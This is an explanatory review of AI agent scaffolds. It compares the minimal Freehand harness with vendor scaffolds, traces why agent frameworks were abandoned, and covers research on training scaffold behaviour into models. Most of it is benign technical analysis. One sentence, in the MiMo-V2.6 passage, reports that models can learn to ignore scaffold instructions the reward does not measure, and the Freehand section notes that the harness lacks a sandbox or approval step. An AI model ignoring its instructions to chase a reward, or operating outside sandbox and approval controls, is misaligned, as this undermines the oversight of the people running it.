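In Anthropic's account, outdated parts mostly waste money. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freehand* that these parts also make results worse on frontier models. Freehand is an open-source scaffold from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, released in December 2026. The researchers object to decisions built into a scaffold before the model has seen the task, which they say support weaker models but restrict stronger ones.

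Freehand removes the prescribed workflow, the specialized tools, the fixed time limits and the rule that triggers compaction at a set threshold. It keeps a command shell, in which the model chooses the time limit for each command, and a conversation history that the model can edit. After every turn, a meter shows the context size, tokens used, cost and elapsed time. Freehand's fixed instructions and tool description take up about 350 tokens, according to *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026). Codex starts with about 15,100 tokens and 23 tools, and Claude Code with about 8,500 tokens.

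The researchers compared Freehand with each developer's own scaffold in 11 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and the five benchmarks included command-line tasks and operating a desktop computer. Freehand scored higher in all 11 pairings, by 5.1 points on average, and cost 49% less. The margin was widest on the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.1, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand at $3.96 per task and 68.3% in Codex at $14.94.

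If each comparison were a coin toss, 11 wins out of 11 would happen about once in 2,000 tries. The settings aren't fully independent because they share models and benchmarks, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The main reason for caution is that the researchers tested their own scaffold.

With lower-tier models, the vendor scaffolds won instead. *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026) reports that Freehand trailed by 5 to 7 points on those models, a figure taken from another website. Relative to Freehand, then, a vendor scaffold's gain goes from clearly positive on weaker models to about −5 on frontier models. This is consistent with scaffold gains turning into losses as models improve, but a comparison of different models at one point in time cannot establish that.

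It is also unclear which of the changes helped. Zeng and colleagues report that Freehand beat a scaffold that had only a command shell but imposed a fixed workflow and time limits, so having fewer tools cannot fully explain its advantage. Freehand has fewer rules, but it also has a meter and an editable history. The meter provides facts about cost and time that no model could otherwise know, however capable, so part of Freehand's advantage may come from something it adds.

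A small scaffold is not necessarily cheap or accurate. With Claude Opus 4.8, mini-SWE-agent cost nearly three times as much per task as Claude Code, perhaps because its unshortened history makes every prompt longer than the last. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that in Liu and Han's larger test, the most elaborate and most minimal scaffolds were statistically equivalent in accuracy to within five points. That margin is nearly as large as Freehand's average lead, and Liu and Han excluded the hardest tasks, so the results need not conflict.

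Freehand also drops parts that never stood in for a missing ability. VibeTested's *Freehand (Microsoft)* (2026) notes that it has no sandbox and runs commands without asking for approval. Such controls are still needed as models improve, and weak ones can become dangerous. For example, developers often give an agent a password-like access token with narrow permissions. Anthropic points out that this precaution assumes the model can do little with a limited token, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve. In its hosted agents, Anthropic therefore keeps tokens where the code that Claude writes cannot reach them.

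### How a fixed rule can hold back a capable model

If a scaffold stops every command after 20 seconds, a model can give the correct command for a 35-second build and get back only a timeout message, with no error in the code to fix. Repeating the command fails in the same way. The model can try to work around the limit, such as by starting the build in the background and checking on it later, but each attempt uses up a turn and adds text to the context. The run may reach its turn limit before the build finishes. The model may well know that builds take longer than 20 seconds, but the scaffold gives it no way to set a longer time limit.

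In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) tested this case as part of a small experiment inspired by Freehand. They wrote two scaffolds and ran 64 jobs across eight tasks on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The first scaffold imposed a workflow, four tools and the 20-second limit. The second let the model set its own limit, up to 300 seconds. On the 35-second build, both models spent eight to ten turns struggling with the first scaffold's fixed limit, and one of four attempts succeeded. With the second scaffold, both models chose a longer limit and finished in three turns, and all four attempts succeeded.

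On the seven ordinary tasks, every run passed in both scaffolds, and the minimal one cost 13–17% less and was 17–22% faster. The smaller model, Haiku 5.5, also did better with less structure, so the experiment did not reproduce the reversal that Zeng and colleagues found on lower-tier models. It could hardly have done so, because extra structure had no failures to prevent on the ordinary tasks, which Alfred and Bob suggest were too easy. The fixed time limit hurt Haiku at least as much as it hurt Opus, so it looks like a badly chosen setting rather than a once-useful aid that now holds stronger models back.

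A forced workflow does harm in a different way. Suppose the scaffold requires the model to explore, plan, implement and verify, in that order. On a one-line repair, a capable model may see the answer as soon as it opens the file, but it still has to write a plan, which then takes up space in every later prompt. On a harder task, the model writes the plan before it has run anything. If a test then shows that the plan is based on a mistake, an agent free to choose its own steps can start again, but the workflow has already moved on to implementation. Similarly, Rajasekaran kept Anthropic's planner from specifying technical details because a wrong detail in the specification would carry through into all the code that followed.

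Fixed memory rules can discard information the model still needs. According to alokrm, Codex summarizes the history when the context window is 90% full, and DeepSeek Harness shortens any tool output longer than 8,192 characters. Both rules apply regardless of what the next step requires. If shortening the output removes the line that explains a failure, the model has to run the tool again or guess.

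Anthropic has measured how much a capable model can gain from making such decisions itself. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that require searching the web, Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when Anthropic let it write code to filter its own tool results, instead of placing every result in the context. The fixed rule of including every result therefore lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy, but the article gives no matching figure for an older model, so it is unclear whether the rule was once useful.

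Leaving a decision to the model works only if the model decides well. In tests by Li and colleagues, the lean scaffold PI left time limits to the model. This suited GPT-6 Astra but let some runs hang. Claude Opus 5, also a frontier model, did far worse in PI than in OpenHands, so a developer cannot tell from a model's general strength alone which rules it still needs.

### Harder tasks and new scaffolds

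In Rajasekaran's view, the range of worthwhile scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves". Rajasekaran accepts that some problems will disappear if developers wait for the next model. But a stronger model also makes harder tasks feasible, and some of those will need support that nobody had reason to build before. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) draws a similar distinction, in which extra structure mainly fills gaps in weaker models on short tasks and helps stronger models with complex ones.

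Anthropic's other work includes scaffold parts that became useful only when models got better at using them. On BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% no matter how large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Better searching and reasoning must explain some of that rise, but Sonnet's flat score suggests that it could not use extra compaction to improve its answers.

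Notes kept in files followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 both had access to a memory folder during a long game of Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had filled the folder with notes it did not need. It had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar-like creatures. Opus 4.6 had won three of the game's badges and had ten organized files, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

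The structure of Anthropic's hosted agents changed in a similar way. Earlier models could not reliably decide which of several computing environments to send work to, so Anthropic put everything in one. As the models improved, that single environment became the limitation, because when it failed, the agent lost the state of everything it was working on. The newer design lets one agent use many environments, and it puts more software around the model than the old design did.

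These examples make it plausible that useful scaffolds move to harder tasks, but they don't measure the gain on those tasks. Freehand's results count against the assumption that difficult work needs more rules, since the scaffold with the fewest presets won on demanding benchmarks. The two positions are compatible if the parts worth adding give a strong model new resources, such as an independent check or another computer to work on, and let the model choose its method. Rajasekaran's music program would have been a good test, but the article doesn't report whether Opus 4.6 was given the same request alone.

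## Abandoned agent frameworks and why they were dropped

Developers have dropped whole frameworks as well as individual scaffold parts, but in the six cases below they mostly gave reasons other than newer models making the framework unnecessary. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a 2026 blog post, predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all scaffold code. The reasons developers gave offer little evidence that this had already happened to these earlier frameworks.

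| Software | What it supplied | Dates | Replaced by | Makers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAGI | A loop that created, ran and reordered tasks | March 2023 to September 2024 | A new framework with the same name | A simpler core was a better start |
| ChatGPT plugins | Access to outside services | March 2023 to April 2024 | Custom chatbots called GPTs | Too little demand |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | Stored conversations and a tool loop | November 2023 to August 2026 | Responses and Conversations APIs | More flexible, faster and easier to use |
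| Microsoft's AutoGen | Coordination of several agents | 2023 to October 2025, when new features stopped | Microsoft Agent Framework | One framework instead of two |
| Manus's to-do file | A plan the agent kept rewriting | In use by March 2025, gone by October | A separate planner agent | Wasted tokens |
| The tools of Vercel's d0 | 18 specialized tools for querying data | Until 2025 | A command shell | Fragile, slow and hard to maintain |

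### Business reasons and early failures

AutoGen is the clearest case of a framework dropped for business reasons. In October 2025, after two years and 98 releases, Microsoft merged it with Semantic Kernel, its framework for business software. Eric Zhu, an AutoGen maintainer, wrote in Microsoft's *AutoGen Update* that the company used both and wanted to combine the best of each. According to InfoQ (2025), developers previously had to choose between innovation and production stability. Zhu doesn't mention better models. The most significant change in the new framework is an interface for defining multi-step, multi-agent workflows as graphs, which suggests Microsoft didn't think better models had made workflows unnecessary.

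ChatGPT plugins let services such as Expedia work inside the chatbot. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying they "don't have product market fit", which roughly means that not enough people wanted them. The need to connect ChatGPT to other services remained. Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* traces OpenAI's move from plugins to GPTs, then to apps, and back to plugins.

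BabyAGI probably came too early. Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describes a script by Yohei Nakajima in which a language model turned a user's goal into tasks, carried them out and reordered the rest. A vector database, which finds text by similarity of meaning, stored the results. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that BabyAGI and the similar AutoGPT gave models more autonomy than they could handle. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. A 90% success rate would require about 99.5% reliability at each step. (This assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes.)

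If McAteer is right, BabyAGI provided little benefit that a later model could make redundant, and its basic idea became more useful as models improved. McAteer credits Claude Code's success in 2025 to letting the model control the loop again once the model was reliable enough.

In *BabyAGI*, Nakajima explains that attempts to expand the project had shown that the best approach was "to build the simplest thing that can build itself". Nakajima was also maintaining the new version alone, on nights and weekends. The dates alone could suggest that a new model prompted the change, since the archived copy of the original BabyAGI is from September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview.

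### Simpler designs and stronger models

Vercel, a web hosting company, built an agent called d0 to turn employees' questions into database queries. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports that the original version succeeded 80% of the time. Vercel then replaced its 18 tools with a single tool for running shell commands and let Claude Opus 4.5 read the files describing the company's data. The new version succeeded 100% of the time, ran 3.5 times as fast and used 37% fewer tokens. Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* describes the old version as fragile, slow and in need of constant maintenance.

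If the 18-tool version ran on an older model, part of the improvement came from Opus 4.5. If both versions ran on Opus 4.5, the comparison suggests that the tools were hurting the model's performance, but it gives no evidence that they had ever helped. Some specialized tools are still worthwhile. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* describes an experiment by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust in which SQL, the standard database query language, was still the most direct way to get clearly structured data. The shell was better for exploring files and checking results.

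Manus is a general-purpose agent that launched in March 2025. By July its developers had rebuilt the framework four times, each time after finding a better way to arrange the model's context (Ji, 2025, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*). By October they had rebuilt it five times. In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji, the company's co-founder, attributes the biggest improvements to removing unnecessary tricks and "trusting the model a little more". These improvements may reflect absorption, but Ji gives no scores and also describes changes with other causes.

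Early versions of Manus kept a plan in a file called todo.md. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, and rewriting the plan kept the goals near the end of the context, where the model was less likely to lose track of them. But in some tasks in spring 2025, about a third of the agent's actions went into updating the file. Manus replaced the file with a separate agent that manages the plan. Ji says that the file still works but that the new arrangement saves tokens.

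Ji also cites a new interface as a cause. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting tools to models, changed Manus from an agent with a small, fixed set of actions into one that users could extend indefinitely, so the old design would have needed changing even if models had not improved.

Open Deep Research, a research agent from LangChain, is the clearest candidate for a case where models learned to do what the scaffolding had done. According to *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, Lance Martin built the first version in 2024 as a fixed workflow. One model call split a request into report sections, parallel workers researched and wrote them, and a final step joined the results. The workflow didn't use tool calling because models were unreliable at it. Once they improved, Martin switched to a multi-agent system, which still wrote the sections in parallel. The reports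 came out disjointed, so he moved all the writing into one final step.

Dropping the fixed workflow is a good example of absorption, because models could now make decisions that the code had made for them. Dropping parallel writing is a weaker example, because agents that write separately and communicate poorly would probably produce disjointed reports even if each wrote better. That part of the design may never have worked well.

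### The Assistants API and its timing

OpenAI's Assistants API let developers build agents without writing their own agent loop. An *assistant* bundled a model with instructions and tools, a *thread* stored the conversation on OpenAI's servers, and a *run* executed the assistant on a thread. On August 26, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut the API down a year later. It had released GPT-5 less than three weeks earlier, but the timing alone does not show that GPT-5 made the Assistants API unnecessary.

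In an earlier statement quoted in the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, OpenAI had already promised to retire the interface once the newer Responses API had matching features. It described the Responses API as "more flexible, faster, and easier to use", based on feedback from developers. OpenAI later announced that the features matched, in an email reproduced in *Deprecation Notice*. Winsome Marketing's *OpenAI Just Killed Its First API* interprets the shutdown as an admission that the original design was flawed, which is compatible with OpenAI's stated reasons. Neither explanation requires a model to have learned to do what the Assistants API did.

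The timing is weaker evidence than what happened to the functions. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* assigns the tool loop, retries and history trimming to the developer's application code, so developers who followed it still had a scaffold but had to maintain more of it themselves.

OpenAI then took back much of that work. On September 10, 2026, fifteen days after the shutdown, it released the Agents API, a hosted version of the scaffold behind Codex. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists session orchestration, context compaction and recovery among the jobs OpenAI handles. In *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), the company says that useful agents need a powerful harness to manage context, use tools efficiently and coordinate subagents. It had released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, a week earlier, so it still thought agents needed a harness even with that model available.

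Changing interfaces also makes before-and-after comparisons misleading. OpenAI's email ruled out support for new models in the Assistants API, so a developer who wanted a new model also had to change interfaces. A new interface can improve results without a new model. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (2026) says that moving Codex entirely to the Responses API reportedly made better use of stored prompts and raised SWE-bench scores. If an application improved after leaving the Assistants API, the model, the interface and the rewritten code could all have contributed.

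The same confusion arises when a vendor adds a function to its developer tools. In the Manus webinar, Martin mentions that Anthropic added a feature to its developer kit that removes old tool results, around the release of Claude 4.5. A team that then deleted its own code for removing them might credit the new model, although Anthropic's software would now be doing that work.

### What would count as absorption

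Testing whether a new model has absorbed a whole framework takes the same four runs as testing any other scaffold: the old framework and a minimal scaffold, each on both the old and new models. If the new model has absorbed the framework, the framework's gain should disappear on that model, and the transcripts should show the model doing unaided what the framework used to do.

An old framework may need an adapter before it can be tested fairly on a new model. GPT-6 Astra supports tool calling only through the Responses API, so a framework that calls tools through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface would fail with it even if the framework's design were still useful. Frameworks that struggled on their original models, such as BabyAGI, also need retesting because they might do well on current ones.

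Neither Zhu's notice nor OpenAI's migration guide reports such a test. Rodionov's study of puzzle-game scaffolds came close, but it tested a new scaffold rather than an abandoned framework.

Manus runs a related check every month or two. Its developers keep the architecture fixed and switch from a weaker model to a stronger one. If the architecture gains a lot from the switch, Ji considers it more likely to last. This is a sensible way to find designs that hold strong models back, but it does not measure whether the architecture still contributes anything. In the notation used earlier for scaffold gains,

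score(new, *s*) − score(old, *s*) = [score(new, *b*) − score(old, *b*)] + [*G*(*s*, new) − *G*(*s*, old)]

Manus measures how much its architecture's score improves with a stronger model. Suppose the architecture scores 50% on a weaker model and 70% on a stronger one, while a minimal scaffold scores 40% and 70%. The architecture's 20-point improvement looks good, even though its advantage over the minimal scaffold has fallen from 10 points to zero. Running the minimal scaffold on both models would reveal this loss.

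### Ideas that outlived their packages

Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven scaffolds and found no agent that imported a general-purpose framework such as LangChain or AutoGen. The frameworks' ideas seem to have survived, however, since tool loops are common in these systems and many have subagents. LangChain has since built its own scaffold, Deep Agents, which includes subagents, a planning tool based on to-do lists and a memory file.

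Other ideas survived in direct successors. OpenAI released Swarm, a small experimental library for coordinating agents, in October 2024 and replaced it with its Agents SDK in March 2025. Chen (2026) notes that the replacement kept Swarm's method for handing work from one agent to another and added safeguards, activity records and stored sessions. Zhu told AutoGen users that the interface for a single agent would be almost identical in Microsoft's new framework.

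An idea may survive after it has stopped helping, since developers may copy a familiar feature without testing it. Published notices are also a biased sample, because a company promoting a successor has a reason to explain why the successor is better, while the maintainer of a small project may stop working on it without explaining why.

Some techniques did fall out of use in particular settings. None of the eleven scaffolds searches code with vector embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning stored in databases like BabyAGI's. They use text search and similar methods instead. Manus does too, because each session starts in a new environment and users would have to wait while it built an index. Ji would still use a vector index for long-term memory or a company's knowledge base. Whether vector search is worth using therefore depends partly on how much material there is to search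 and how quickly the user needs an answer, as well as on the model.

### Code lifetime and technique lifetime

A code base lasts from its release until its maintainers stop developing it or shut it down. A technique stays useful as long as adding it to a current model improves the results, or achieves the same results at lower cost. Swarm's code lasted about five months before OpenAI replaced it, and the Assistants API lasted nearly three years, but neither figure measures how long the gains from a technique lasted. The tool loop that Yao and colleagues described in 2022 is still standard, although developers have rewritten the code around it many times. A technique can also stop being useful while the rest of its scaffold remains in service, as happened with Anthropic's context resets.

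Developers still spend time and money replacing short-lived code. OpenAI's migration guide recommended turning each assistant into a reusable prompt object, which holds the instructions and tool settings. On June 3, 2026, almost three months before the Assistants API closed, OpenAI announced that it would shut down prompt objects too, on November 30. It now recommends moving the prompt's contents into application code. A developer who followed both recommendations would have moved the same instructions twice without any evidence that the instructions had stopped working.

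## How scaffold behaviour is trained into models

Absorption happens when training moves a scaffold's techniques into the model, and there are three routes to it.

In *distillation*, a developer records a model solving tasks with a scaffold's help, then trains a model on the transcripts. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of a transcript more likely given the tokens before it, so the model becomes more likely to write a plan or run a check without the scaffold. In *reinforcement learning inside a scaffold*, the model learns from the scores of its own attempts using the scaffold, so it needs no transcripts to imitate. The third route is *general capability gains*, in which a model gets better at reasoning and coding through training that never involved the scaffold, and then no longer needs the scaffold's help.

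### Harness-Zero

The most detailed published case of distillation from a complete scaffold is *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, September 2026). It used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, running errands across simulated apps, and working out which chemicals react to make a given product. The baseline was a minimal scaffold with a single shell tool. For each kind of task, AI agents built a specialized scaffold over three rounds, reading the model's failed attempts and adding tools, rules and notes. The chemistry scaffold, for example, had a tool that proposed possible reactions and a check that rejected answers with atoms missing.

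The specialized scaffolds raised the model's average score from 23.3% to 41.7%. The aim was to keep that gain after removing them.

Training directly on transcripts from the specialized scaffold did not work. On the chemistry problems, the small model solved 12% in the minimal scaffold both before and after training on its own transcripts. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 62% of the training problems in the specialized scaffold, but training the small model on those transcripts lowered its score to 3%. It had learned to call tools that the minimal scaffold didn't have, and many of its attempts ran out of turns.

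Ye and colleagues got around this by having a second agent translate the scaffold's guidance into actions the small model (the student) could take. The student works in the minimal scaffold and proposes one step at a time. Before each step runs, the second agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks it against a private copy of the specialized scaffold's rules and notes. It allows sound steps and replaces poor ones with corrected steps that use only the shell. It can't see the answer or inspect the student's working environment.

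Many of the spreadsheet tasks, for instance, include a few filled-in cells that show what the user wants, and models often overwrite them. The specialized scaffold compared the spreadsheet before and after the agent's edits, and blocked the agent from finishing if those cells had changed. The second agent can't run that comparison itself, so if the student tries to finish without it, the second agent replaces the student's final message with a shell command that writes and runs a short comparison script. The transcript then reads as if the student had thought of the check, and it contains only actions the student can repeat later.

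Ye and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on such transcripts for each kind of task, then removed the specialized scaffold and the second agent.

| Task | Before training, minimal scaffold | Before training, specialized scaffold | After training, minimal scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Simulated apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
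| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained models scored an average of 2.6 points higher than the original model with its scaffold attached, and used between 27% and 87% fewer input tokens per task. That lead could be chance, because with only 100 test tasks in two of the domains and 56 groups of tasks in the other, each average has a standard error of about three points. The 21-point gain over the untrained model is far too large to be chance. A single model trained on all three kinds of task averaged 35.8%, so combining the scaffolds in one set of weights lost some of the benefit.

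The second agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a much stronger model than the student, so the student might have learned from it rather than from the scaffold. The controls mostly rule this out on chemistry. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the steps without the scaffold's guidance, the trained student scored 11%. When the reviewer could also see the correct answers, nearly all of the training transcripts succeeded, but the student still scored only 15%. With the scaffold's guidance and no answers, it scored 30%.

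The simulated apps are a weaker case because about two-thirds of the final gain was possible without the specialized scaffold. Review without the scaffold's guidance took the student from 26.8% to 48.2%, and training it on its own successful attempts took it to 50.0%.

The transcripts provide more direct evidence that the trained model learned the behaviors the scaffold had produced. Ye and colleagues identified 28 behaviors, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it. For each one, they selected the tasks on which the untrained model showed the behavior only with the specialized scaffold. On those tasks, the trained model showed the behavior 82.3% of the time on average. That figure probably slightly overstates the effect of training. The untrained model's rate without the scaffold is zero only because of how the researchers selected the tasks, and on a second run it would presumably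 show some of the behaviors by chance.

Chemistry was the only domain where the trained model scored lower than the model with the scaffold attached, at 30% against 38%. The spreadsheet and app scaffolds mainly contained procedures, which a transcript can demonstrate. The chemistry scaffold also contained knowledge about reactions and working code for testing candidates, and training on 500 transcripts did not fully replace them.

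### What a model of the same size cannot learn

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) reached a more pessimistic result in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They asked whether a model can learn, without getting bigger, to do alone what it does with a scaffold. Most of their experiments used models of about 680,000 weights, small enough to train from scratch many times. The tasks included writing strings of correctly nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target.

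Their main scaffold uses backtracking. The model proposes a step, and a verifier estimates *V*, the chance that the model will go on to finish correctly. The scaffold then undoes the step with probability

*p* = max(*ε*, 1 − *V*(after) / *V*(before))

where *ε* is a small minimum. If a step cuts the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, the scaffold undoes it three times in four. The model and scaffold together form the teacher. The student is a model of the same size, trained on the teacher's full transcripts, including the verifier's scores and every undone step. In the test, it works alone.

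When Gai and colleagues trained the student from scratch on the transcripts, it did worse than the underlying model without a scaffold. When they instead trained the underlying model further on the transcripts, its performance stayed about the same, well below the teacher's. Using twenty times as many transcripts or training for longer barely changed the result.

Three other changes did narrow the gap:

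- **A larger student.** With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest students overtook the teacher. With A\*, a more systematic search method, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 but never closed.
- **A simpler scaffold.** Gai and colleagues replaced the backtracking rule with one that deletes the last four brackets whenever the verifier flags an error. On familiar bracket strings, the student reached 97%, close to the 99.6% of a teacher with a perfect verifier. On unfamiliar ones, it reached 68%, compared with 87%.
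- **Longer written reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model trained to write out at least 19 of them did as well alone as it did with a scaffold.

The student loses the verifier as well as the loop. A perfect verifier gives the teacher correct information that the student must infer, so some of the gap may come from missing information rather than from the student's size. Training on transcripts made with a learned, imperfect verifier did not close the gap either.

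Gai and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no amount of training could teach a limited student to do what some scaffolds do. In their example, the task is to determine whether a traveler can get from one given place to another on a map of *N* places joined by one-way roads. The underlying model only answers whether a road runs directly from one place to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the places reached so far and queries the model about roads leading out of them until it finds no new places. This always gives the right answer after at most *N*² queries. The student has to answer from the whole map by itself.

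The theorem assumes that the student has a fixed number of layers, however large the map, and that its size and numerical precision stay within standard limits. It also assumes that the student's written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of tokens. Such a student can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. The map problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, whose problems need very little memory if the machine is allowed to guess. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no student of this kind can answer correctly for every map.

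Short reasoning doesn't help because there are too few ways to write it. With *k* possible symbols and *c* log₂ *n* steps, the number of possible transcripts is

*k*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = *n*^(*c* log₂ *k*)

which grows only as a power of *n*. A circuit could check all of them side by side with just two extra layers, so the short reasoning adds nothing that fixed depth could not already do.

The theorem covers all possible maps as they grow arbitrarily large. A student model could still be right about most maps of practical size. It could also avoid the theorem's limit by reasoning at greater length, as current reasoning models do.

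These results are compatible with Harness-Zero, whose student still had a loop and a shell, so it could take many turns, run programs and store results in files. Gai's student had to reproduce the whole search in one response. Together, the two papers suggest that training can teach a model the procedures a scaffold enforces, but that the model still benefits from repeated calls and outside storage, which a minimal scaffold provides.

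A test with a real language model supports the same conclusion. Gai and colleagues used a scaffold in which Qwen3-1.7B writes several solutions to a competition mathematics problem, then combines them in stages. With 85 model calls per problem, the scaffold solved 43.6% of problems, compared with about 31% for the model without the scaffold. A student model of the same size, trained to produce the whole process in one response, leveled off near 36%, so it kept roughly two-fifths of the gain. A 4-billion-parameter student matched the scaffold's score, but a larger model is presumably already better at mathematics, so it may have learned the scaffold's method no better than the small one did.

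### Reinforcement learning through four scaffolds

A common method of reinforcement learning, GRPO, has the model try the same task several times. Each attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training weights its actions by

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

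In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models in existing coding scaffolds without modifying the scaffolds. Their software sits between the scaffold and the model and records every token they exchange. They trained four copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 293 programming tasks, each in a different scaffold, and tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in that same scaffold.

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
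|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

The gains range from 0.6 to 22.6 points, mainly because the model's starting scores differed so much between scaffolds. In Qwen Code, the scaffold made for Qwen models, the gain of 0.6 points is only three tasks out of 500 and could easily be chance. Codex was unfamiliar to the model, and Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain there to learning its tools and how to submit work. Even after training, the copy trained in Codex solved fewer tasks than the untrained model did in Pi or Qwen Code. Most of the 22.6 points therefore seem to come from programming ability that the model already had but could not use in Codex.

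*LEGO-RL* (2026) found a smaller version of this pattern with the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 6.4 points in OpenHands, 5.8 in Claude Code and 9.4 in OpenCode, where it had started lowest.

### Coupling between model and scaffold

Training a model in one scaffold can make it perform worse in another. A gain that depends on this pairing lasts only while the model and scaffold are used together. Xu and colleagues did not test for this dependence, because they scored each copy of the model only in the scaffold it was trained in.

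*Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports some severe cases in which training a model in one scaffold made it worse in another. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on successful transcripts from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One of their benchmarks requires the model to call a series of functions over several turns, and its scaffolds differ mainly in how the model has to write the calls. After training on transcripts with native tool calls, the model improved from 44.6% to 53.8% in that format, but its score fell from 33.5% to 0.1% in a scaffold that required calls written as JSON text.

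Training on transcripts from three scaffolds together avoided the collapse and raised the JSON score to 50.2%. It worked less well on scaffolds outside the training set, where the model did better than the worst of the models trained on a single scaffold but beat the untrained model on only two of the four benchmarks.

Lee and colleagues then asked whether a model that fails in a new scaffold has lost the knowledge needed for the task or only the ability to use the scaffold. They devised an exercise called rehearsal, in which the instructions state exactly which actions to take, so the model practices using the scaffold without having to solve anything. For the function-calling benchmark, they tested the model with native tool calls after four kinds of training:

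| Training | Score with native tool calls |
|---|---|
| None | 44.6% |
| Solving tasks in the other formats | 8.5% |
| Rehearsal with native tool calls | 32.5% |
| Both | 58.8% |

Training in other formats and rehearsal each made the model worse alone, but a model given both scored 14 points higher than the untrained model. The model must have learned something useful in the other formats, since adding rehearsal, which contained almost none of the problem-solving, was enough for the model to use it. After a change of scaffold, a developer may therefore recover a lost gain fairly cheaply by teaching the model the new interface.

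Reinforcement learning caused less damage than distillation. On a benchmark of medical record tasks, training the same small model in one scaffold raised its score there from 36.1% to 59.8%, and its scores in three other scaffolds stayed level or rose. However, Lee and colleagues' distillation trained the model to predict the whole transcript, including the scaffold's own messages, while their reinforcement learning trained it only on the tokens it had written. That difference could account for some of the collapse under distillation.

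It is easier to avoid harming a model's performance in other scaffolds than to improve it. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on attempts from four scaffolds. Two versions of the method raised its average score in those scaffolds by 0.48 and 0.77 points, but neither significantly improved its score in a minimal scaffold left out of training. The choice of scaffold made a difference of 7.13 points, about ten times as much as the training. These are weak tests of reinforcement learning because the model solved only 2% to 9% of the tasks and learned from a fixed set of old attempts. *HarnessBandit* (2026) trained a smaller model across six scaffolds. In a scaffold left out of training, the model solved more tasks at least once in three tries, but did not solve more tasks in all three.

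Some developers now train models not to depend on a single scaffold. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the model of that name, warns that training in one scaffold may tie the model's strategies to that scaffold's details. The model's developers therefore built many small scaffolds from interchangeable parts and varied them during training. They avoided full commercial scaffolds because these contain many instructions that the reward does not measure, and the model can learn to ignore those instructions.

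Coupling is harder to see in the leading commercial models. If training had tied each model to its developer's product, the model would usually perform best in that product. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks but scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex. Either these models were trained in a wide range of scaffolds or they are capable enough in general to perform well in unfamiliar ones.

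Coupling can distort measurements of retention by raising the gain from a vendor scaffold that the new model trained in. It can also make another company's scaffold appear to lose its value at the same time, because the new model has had less practice with that scaffold's tools.

### Telling the routes apart

To show that distillation caused an improvement, a researcher needs to compare the same model before and after training, and to include a control that received similar training without the scaffold's content. Ye and colleagues did both, so they could attribute the chemistry gain to the scaffold, but only part of the gain on simulated apps. They don't report testing the trained model with the specialized scaffold reattached, which would show whether the scaffold still improved its performance.

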